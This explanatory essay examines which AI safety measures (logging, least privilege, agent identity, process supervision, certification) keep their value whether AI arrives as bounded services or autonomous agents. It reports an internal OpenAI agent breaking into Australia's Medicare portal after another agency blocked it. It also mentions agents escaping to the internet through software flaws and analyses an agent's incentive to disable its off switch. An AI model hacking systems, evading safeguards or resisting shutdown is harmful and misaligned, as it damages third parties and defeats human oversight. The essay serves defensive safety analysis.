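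Identification between organisations is the least settled part. Amazon recently blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon requires agents to include a short text in each web request, but this proves very little because any program can copy the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* notes that companies have no widely adopted protocol for telling whose agent is visiting, although they solved the equivalent problem for human users years ago.

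The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers, and the organisations that use them, must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

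The Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling property damage claims or doing ordinary software maintenance, so neither the insurer's pipeline nor the maintenance agent would clearly fall under the logging duty. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to record a chain of delegation, so a company could probably comply without being able to say on whose authority a subagent had acted.

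### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents presented to the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent turned to the portal and found a way to run commands on its server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

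The access took place on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia). OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff took several more days to confirm the problem.

| Stage (Australian dates) | Time |
|---|---|
| From the access on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
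| From the email until the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI's run records could have shortened the first stage the most. They evidently existed, because OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, but it had no timely alert. An alert could have triggered when the agent failed to get the data from the first government body and tried another, and OpenAI might then have found the breach within hours. Infosecurity Magazine argues that when a system blocks an agent's request, the agent's search for another route should be visible and subject to control. However, many harmless agents also try a second website after the first one fails, so an alert on every such case would be useless. An alert on instructions that make a remote server list its own files would be much more specific.

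Services Australia's server logs might have exposed the breach even earlier, if they recorded the unusual commands and someone had checked them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The logs probably would not have shown who was responsible. An agent ID could have, if OpenAI's network attached it to every outgoing request and the agent couldn't remove it. If the ID included a contact address, the agency could have contacted OpenAI instead of waiting for OpenAI to write.

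Tighter permissions on the portal would not have helped much, because the agent needed no account or password. A limit on OpenAI's side would have had to distinguish ordinary queries from malicious ones sent through the same public form.

No technical record would have shortened the second stage, because by then OpenAI knew. Notification was voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament. Australia plans to make reporting compulsory in legislation due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A three-day deadline, for example, would have removed at least 26 of the 83 days between the access and the email. In the United States, notifying the government is included in ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response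 Practices* lists their main steps).

OpenAI's email also sat unread for almost 36 hours because it went to an inbox for public tips that the agency's security staff checked once a day. An agreed address for urgent reports would have been an easy improvement.

### Whether this is the most transferable work

Audit logs, least privilege and protection of model weights are arguably the safety work that depends least on whether AI arrives as services or agents. Audit logs and least privilege work whether or not a system follows a preset path. Work on agent identity depends more on which kind of AI arrives. A method for tracing authority through five subagents would be very valuable if agents were widely used, but it would lose most of that value if companies kept using pipelines with one service account each.

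Logs that nobody monitors give poor warning of a problem, but they can still help a company repair the damage afterward. Companies have to rely on automated review because a person reading one run per minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to read a billion runs. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held the evidence for weeks before finding it, but without those records it could not have told Services Australia what the agent had read. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a simple test of whether a company's logs are good enough for this, which is to pick one important action an agent took in the previous week and try to explain it from existing records alone. The explanation should cover which documents and messages the agent had read, because a list of commands may not show why it ran them.

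A more serious objection is that a capable agent can work around permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal package service that they had legitimate reasons to use, and the Medicare agent got past a portal's restrictions without any credentials. Permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and the models best at finding software flaws are also the ones companies most need to restrict. Permissions should therefore lose some of their value per agent as hacking ability improves. They would lose much less value for the insurer's extraction call, which has no tools for probing for flaws.

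Least privilege still helps against a capable agent. An agent that has to bypass a control to exceed its permissions is more likely to leave a refused request or an unusual command in the log, and if it succeeds, it starts with access to fewer systems. Neither benefit applies when the agent does harm with access it properly holds. A maintenance agent could submit a subtly flawed change through the approved route, and an engineer could approve it, with both identities correctly recorded. Preventing that requires a competent review of the change.

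Identity schemes can also harm privacy. If every agent carried an ID linked to its user, websites could connect a person's medical questions, purchases and political reading, even where the person would otherwise have browsed anonymously. A scheme could reduce this risk by showing websites only that a registered operator is accountable for the agent, and releasing the user's name only in an investigation. The operator, however, could still link the user's name to their activity.

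Large companies might use identification to shut out competitors, since an online shop that can recognise agents can admit its own and block all others. Amazon objects to Meta's Muse on security grounds, saying it appears to capture customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. A shop with weaker reasons could block agents in the same way, and a small developer would have far less power than Meta to contest it. Registration fees or costly certification would further favour large firms. Open standards would make IDs cheaper, but they wouldn't oblige shops to accept them.

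These last two objections apply to IDs that outsiders can read, and hardly at all to a company's internal records of its own agents. They support Chan and colleagues' suggestion of concentrating IDs where an agent could have a large effect. An agent that only reads public pages could remain anonymous under such a rule. However, the Medicare agent began with what looked like ordinary research, so it would have seemed to qualify for the exemption.

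## Safety work that loses its value if agents dominate

Much of the research that followed Drexler's report transfers less well to agents than logs and least privilege do, because researchers designed it for systems of bounded services. Three lists of research priorities from 2019 to 2021 contain much of this work.

### Three lists for a services world

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo summarises Drexler's priorities. Technical researchers would study how a whole system of services behaves, especially which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures could make it dangerous. They would also work on how to specify bounded tasks. Drexler sees safety as a series of adjustments rather than one problem that people must solve correctly the first time, so safety experts would keep advising developers as services spread. He also thinks services could help people detect and stop anyone building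 an unbounded agent, if the political will existed.

In 2020 a small group tried to choose one technical problem from Drexler's account of AI services, but found that they first had to define "service" and "task". They instead wrote an introduction to the subject, with a simple model in which each service turns inputs into outputs and some services are people. Their research questions include how to keep a system of services from acquiring its own goals, stop errors from spreading, and avoid failures that hit many services at once. They also cover blackmail, unemployment and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets indirectly, for example from how long a computation takes.

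One critic thought most of these questions were part of the older question of how to design a good society, and that economists and political theorists should work on them. The reply was that laws and contracts work on people because people respond to them, and that AI researchers would be needed to build systems that respond similarly.

In 2021, Lee recommended work on simulation tests before release, transparency tools, monitoring after release, and hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents and rewards each one for completing its part.

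The table gives a judgement on which bounding assumptions each item needs and what would be left without them.

| Research topic | Bounding assumptions it needs | What remains without them |
|---|---|---|
| Risky combinations of services | Fixed tasks, differing components | Studies of how groups of agents interact |
| Specifying bounded tasks | Fixed task | Limits on an agent's time, spending and scope |
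| Continual advice and adjustment | Human checks, and failures slow enough to correct | The advisers and their working relationships |
| Services that detect dangerous agents | None, but such agents must still be rare | Detection tools, though prevention may come too late |
| Keeping a system from acquiring goals | Fixed task, preset path | Ways to measure how goal-directed a system is |
| Spreading errors and shared failures | Preset path, differing components | Tests for shared mistakes |
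| Blackmail, side channels, unemployment | None | Nearly everything |
| Simulation tests | Fixed task, short run without memory | Test environments |
| Transparency tools | Fixed task, preset path | Records of what passed between components |
| Monitoring for retraining | Fixed task | The routine for withdrawing and fixing a model |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Fixed tasks for the sub-agents | The technique, though mainly as a way to build agents |

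Lee illustrates simulation testing with an office-cleaning robot. Engineers would first test it in a virtual office, where they can reset everything and create unusual situations. They would then test it in a real room with volunteers and a quick way to stop the robot. Lee considers it critical that the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays the same after release. The software-maintenance agent could break this condition even if nobody retrained its model, because its own notes affect what it does later.

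Hierarchical reinforcement learning is an odd item on a list of safety work because its top-level agent is close to the overseer that worried Ngo. Lee makes it conditional on progress with the other three tools, especially simulation, but if agents dominated, companies would develop it for profit whether or not those tools were ready.

Lee also discusses tripwires, weaknesses that engineers plant so that a system trying to cheat will exploit them and trigger an alarm. Tripwires are easier to place in narrow tasks, but they still transfer well to agents. OpenAI's honeypot test of Astra, an agent, applies the same idea.

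### Verifying a fixed pipeline from end to end

To verify the claims pipeline, the insurer would test each model call on past claims with known answers, check that every output is in the format the next call requires, and then run claims through the whole sequence. It would repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed a model. Because code fixes the order of the calls, engineers can list every route through the system. A pipeline with one router and three branches, for example, would have three routes.

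This kind of testing can put an upper limit on the error rate. If a random sample of 3,000 past claims produces no serious errors, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for such claims is below about 0.1 percent. With no errors in n tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. This limit applies only while new claims resemble the old ones. A flood that produced thousands of unusual claims in a week would make it unreliable, so verification can fail even when AI arrives as bounded services.

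The company can't list every route the maintenance agent might take. Ten possible actions at each of only 20 steps would give 10^20 sequences. The company could still test a sample, but 3,000 runs of three days each would take nearly 25 years of running time. It could do many of them at once, but somebody would still have to judge 3,000 finished software projects. Even a perfect result would describe only the jobs in the sample, and the company uses an agent because the next job will be different.

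### Approval at every step

Step-by-step approval makes a system wait before each action until a person accepts, changes or rejects it. This protects people if the reviewer understands the action, can tell whether it is harmful from that step alone, and has time to check it. A claims handler reading a draft letter usually meets all three conditions.

An engineer who spent 30 seconds reviewing each of an agent's 10,000 actions would need about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Few people would do it, and in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40 percent of sessions. Approving each action separately also misses harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, however patient the reviewer is.

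Some approvals should survive, and Drexler gives a reason to think they will be the important ones. He argues that the need for fast reactions in markets or on battlefields can justify handing tactical decisions to AI despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it, so competition gives them little incentive to hand over control. By this reasoning, the engineer would stop approving commands but still approve the plan and the release. Ngo's chief executive, who can no longer improve on the AI's strategy, is the obvious counterexample. Drexler's argument seems to hold for as long as human judgement adds something to the AI's advice, and nobody knows how long that will be.

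Human approval at every step could disappear even if AI continues to arrive as bounded services. Customers of several business platforms already run preset workflows with nobody involved, although Lee assumed that a system of services would never become fully "hands-off".

### Supervising the process instead of the result

Developers usually train AI on outcomes, measuring how good the final result is and adjusting the whole system to improve it. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argue for judging the steps instead. They define process-based systems as ones that break tasks down in ways people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step.

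Their main example is a literature review. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one covers similar people, is a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. It would then discard the studies that failed and summarise the rest. People can show a model how to do each step and correct its mistakes, even if nobody will know for years whether the final answer was right.

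Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes three ways to build a system that answers questions from the web:

- Train one network to turn questions into answers, and reward it for good answers.
- Train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, each from human demonstrations or feedback.
- Keep the separate steps, but let the system learn whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, worked this way.

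Drexler's services also fall between the extremes, since each has a clear role in the larger system but developers train it on its own results.

Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. It lets AI help with work where results arrive too late to train on, such as long-range forecasts and policy. It also gives a system less opportunity to game the measure of success. If developers reward a system for results that look good, a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions that measure those results than to do the work.

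The weakness of building a system from meaningful steps is that end-to-end training can almost always raise the score on any single measure. If a company starts with such steps but adjusts every component to improve one overall number, the components gradually lose their separate meanings, and checking one of them no longer reveals much about the system. Ought acknowledges that this happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end networks replaced structured systems.

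Ought hoped that if one part of a process-based system proposed an adjustment that made the components harder to understand, another part might reject it. This is hard to believe of a commercial product, because the people who run it could remove the rule. Cost is a more plausible safeguard. A company that makes robotic arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network. The general networks might perform slightly worse, but their developers can spread the cost of training over many products. That advantage shrinks if running the networks costs more than training them.

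Of the five measures, this one probably transfers best from services to agents. It doesn't need a preset path, because Ought allows the system to divide up the task as it goes. A later training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), applies the idea directly to agents. An overseer scores each action by how good it looks in advance, and training gives the agent no credit for what the action leads to later. The agent then has little reason to learn a scheme that works only after several steps, unless the overseer approves of each step. But it also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. This kind of supervision still needs steps that people can understand, and there may be fewer of them the more an agent's training rewards only finished projects.

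Research on process supervision may be worth doing now even if agents are becoming dominant. Ought expects that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will want to switch to process supervision for the most important uses, and that they will be able to only if someone has already worked out how.

### Certifying a system for one purpose

The European Union's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, while the same model might be nearly unregulated as a tool for sorting holiday photographs. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the requirements. For many uses, the provider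 may assess its own compliance.

The approach suits bounded services because their purpose is known. A regulator can ask how often a system for ranking applicants makes mistakes and whether it treats women worse than men. Article 6 exempts some systems in high-risk fields if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people, which gives providers a small incentive to keep their systems narrow.

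A general agent has no single purpose to certify. Its provider might describe it as an office assistant, but a customer might use it to book travel one day and choose which applicants to interview the next. Under the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. These rules help only partly, because they depend on somebody choosing the new purpose. An agent can enter a regulated field halfway through a job because that looked like the best next step. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and certifying it for research would not have revealed that danger.

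The paperwork keeps some value because risk assessments, test records and named responsible staff are useful for agents too. The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models. None of these duties depend on a declared purpose. If agents dominate, regulators could focus more on the model and an agent's permissions. Experts in one use, such as hiring, would then contribute less to certification, but they would still be needed when something went wrong in their field.

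### Errors that spread between owners

In a services world, the insurer might buy its damage estimates from one company, which buys repair prices from another. A wrong price could then reach dozens of insurers that have never heard of the company that made the mistake. Researchers could model this with methods similar to those for epidemics. If each faulty service feeds k others, and each of those misses the fault with probability m, the average number of new services that one faulty service affects is

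R = k × m

When R is below 1, a single fault affects 1/(1 − R) services on average, including the first. Suppose k is 4. If m is 0.2, R is 0.8 and the average fault affects five services. Reducing m to 0.1 cuts the average to 1.7, while raising it to 0.3 makes R greater than 1, and a fault can then spread through most of the network. (The numbers are invented.)

Separate ownership makes the problem worse. If four of the five affected services belong to other companies, the company that made the mistake bears only part of the damage and may check too little. Researchers could use a model to find where an extra check would prevent the most harm and who would have to be persuaded to pay for it.

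The model depends on the links staying in place and the components being different. If every service runs on the same foundation model, a fault may appear in all of them at once without spreading from one to another. Dung and Mai (2025) argue similarly in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layering alignment techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together.

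If one agent does the work of the whole chain, there are no separate owners for the error to pass between. The methods would still apply to agents from different companies that trade with one another, but researchers would have to estimate the links from logs because the agents would keep changing them. Some of this research also assumes that no single agent is strong enough to take over. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes a project on ecosystems of AI services, partly inspired by Drexler, with this as its defining condition. The project allows for systems that vary in how agent-like they are, so it could remain useful if agents arrive, but not if one becomes dominant.

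### Checked parts and bounded stretches inside an agent

Most safety work on individual services would keep its value if agents dominate, because agents use services. A maintenance agent, for example, calls a test runner and a security scanner, and if the scanner misses a flaw, the agent will release the flawed code. Drexler points out that developers can test stable components separately and reuse them in new systems, without wondering whether a component behaved well only because it had some larger goal. Work on combinations of services would keep less of its value, because a scanner that is reliable on finished programs may be unreliable on the half-written files an agent chooses to give it.

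Developers can also impose bounded structure on an agent, as CaMeL does, or adapt Drexler's idea of resetting components. The company could restart the maintenance agent every evening and let it keep only a one-page summary that the engineer had read. Each day would then resemble a short run followed by a human check.

Restarting an agent each night without its memory would make some of the safety measures for services usable again, but it would slow the work. The agent might spend each morning recovering information it had the night before, while a competitor's agent that ran without restarts would avoid this delay. Bounded structure is therefore most likely to last where the work divides naturally or where a mistake would do more harm than the delay. On an ordinary software project, engineers would probably drop the restarts after a week.

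### Work that could keep the world in services

The value of this research also depends on whether it makes services more likely to prevail. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 units more if they do. A project that raised the probability of a services world by one percentage point would be worth 10 units from that effect alone, as much as the hypothetical pipeline verifier was worth when services were certain. Showing that any one project has such an effect is very hard, but several research programmes aim for it.

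Drexler's 2023 open agency model organises AI systems like the staff of an institution. Some propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and other systems carry it out in bounded steps. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goals and could serve as a check on agents. It would do research by forming theories about the world and answering questions with probabilities. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that controllable tools for defined purposes, such as diagnosing disease, can provide most of what people want from AI. He wants governments to impose safety standards that uncontrollable systems could not meet.

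If these programmes failed to keep agents out, some would keep more of their value than others. Scientist AI would keep much of its value, because companies could still use it to judge what agents propose to do. An open agency's critics and planners could advise an agent's owners, though the owners might stop listening. Tegmark's case depends mainly on legal rules to prevent agents from dominating, and those rules would have little left to protect once they had been abandoned.

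In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he thinks plans like Drexler's avoid the central problem. He expects AI systems to become much more capable rather suddenly, without their good behaviour keeping up. If people divide AI into services, he thinks it likely that either the services will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and so won't matter much, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. He also expects unrestricted systems to improve so quickly that people with restricted ones could not act in time. Soares presents this as a brief reaction to an imagined version of Drexler, and warns that he may have misunderstood Drexler's actual views.

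Drexler's defenders answer that his argument has always allowed any single system to be superintelligent, relying on the others to expose it. The dispute then becomes whether the systems would collude. A related proposal accepts that one component will be very capable and gives it a formal specification of what people want. Software checks the component's designs against the specification before anyone builds them. Supporters call this a stopgap until the theory of alignment catches up. A critic suspects that the danger would arise earlier, while the system was learning enough to produce the designs.

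Soares's second possibility already describes part of present practice. If the insurer's extraction call runs on a general foundation model, the component has general intelligence from the start, and only the scaffold keeps its task small. The scaffold gives little protection in services that produce long plans, which curing diseases or designing better AI would require. His objection therefore defeats the hope that services make alignment unnecessary. It is a much weaker argument against using them to limit harm in the meantime, provided that nobody else builds the unrestricted system first. Tegmark wants the law to secure that condition, and the objection gives reason to think this would be hard but no reason to think it impossible.

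### Work on agents that loses value if services last

Research on agents can lose its value in the same way. One example is research on how to build an agent that lets people shut it down. An agent whose goal is to finish its task has a reason to resist. If finishing is worth V to the agent, being shut down is worth nothing, and the engineer will press the off switch with probability q, then disabling the switch gains the agent qV on average. The agent will disable it whenever qV outweighs the effort.

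One proposed way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to compensate it for the value it would lose by being shut down, so that it gains nothing by interfering. If the compensation were too large, the agent would try to get itself shut down. Even with the right amount, it would have no reason to keep its off switch working.

None of this matters much for the insurer's extraction call. Each call ends within seconds, and the model gains nothing from the next one. Drexler argues more generally that systems built for bounded tasks with a limited time horizon need not seek to preserve themselves or acquire resources, however intelligent they are. Turning off a world of AI services could still be difficult because the companies and customers who depended on them would resist. Drexler expects human organisations that use AI to pursue power and survival quite eagerly. Solving the shutdown problem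 for a single agent would not help with these organisations.

Research on long-run goals would also lose much of its value. It studies whether training gives a model aims that last beyond a single task, whether those aims change as the model learns, and whether the model would protect them from its developers. In a services world, such aims could rarely affect anything, because each call is too short to pursue them and no memory connects one call to the next. The research would still be relevant to planning services and to models that might behave differently in a stronger scaffold.

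Drexler still lists several uses for agent research in a world where dangerous agents are optional. It could help better define bounded tasks for agents that people do want, and identify when a combination of design and task becomes dangerous. It could also show how competition might produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents. That last use overlaps with the 2020 group's question about how to keep a system of services from acquiring goals, so a researcher who had spent years on agents could move to that question without starting again.
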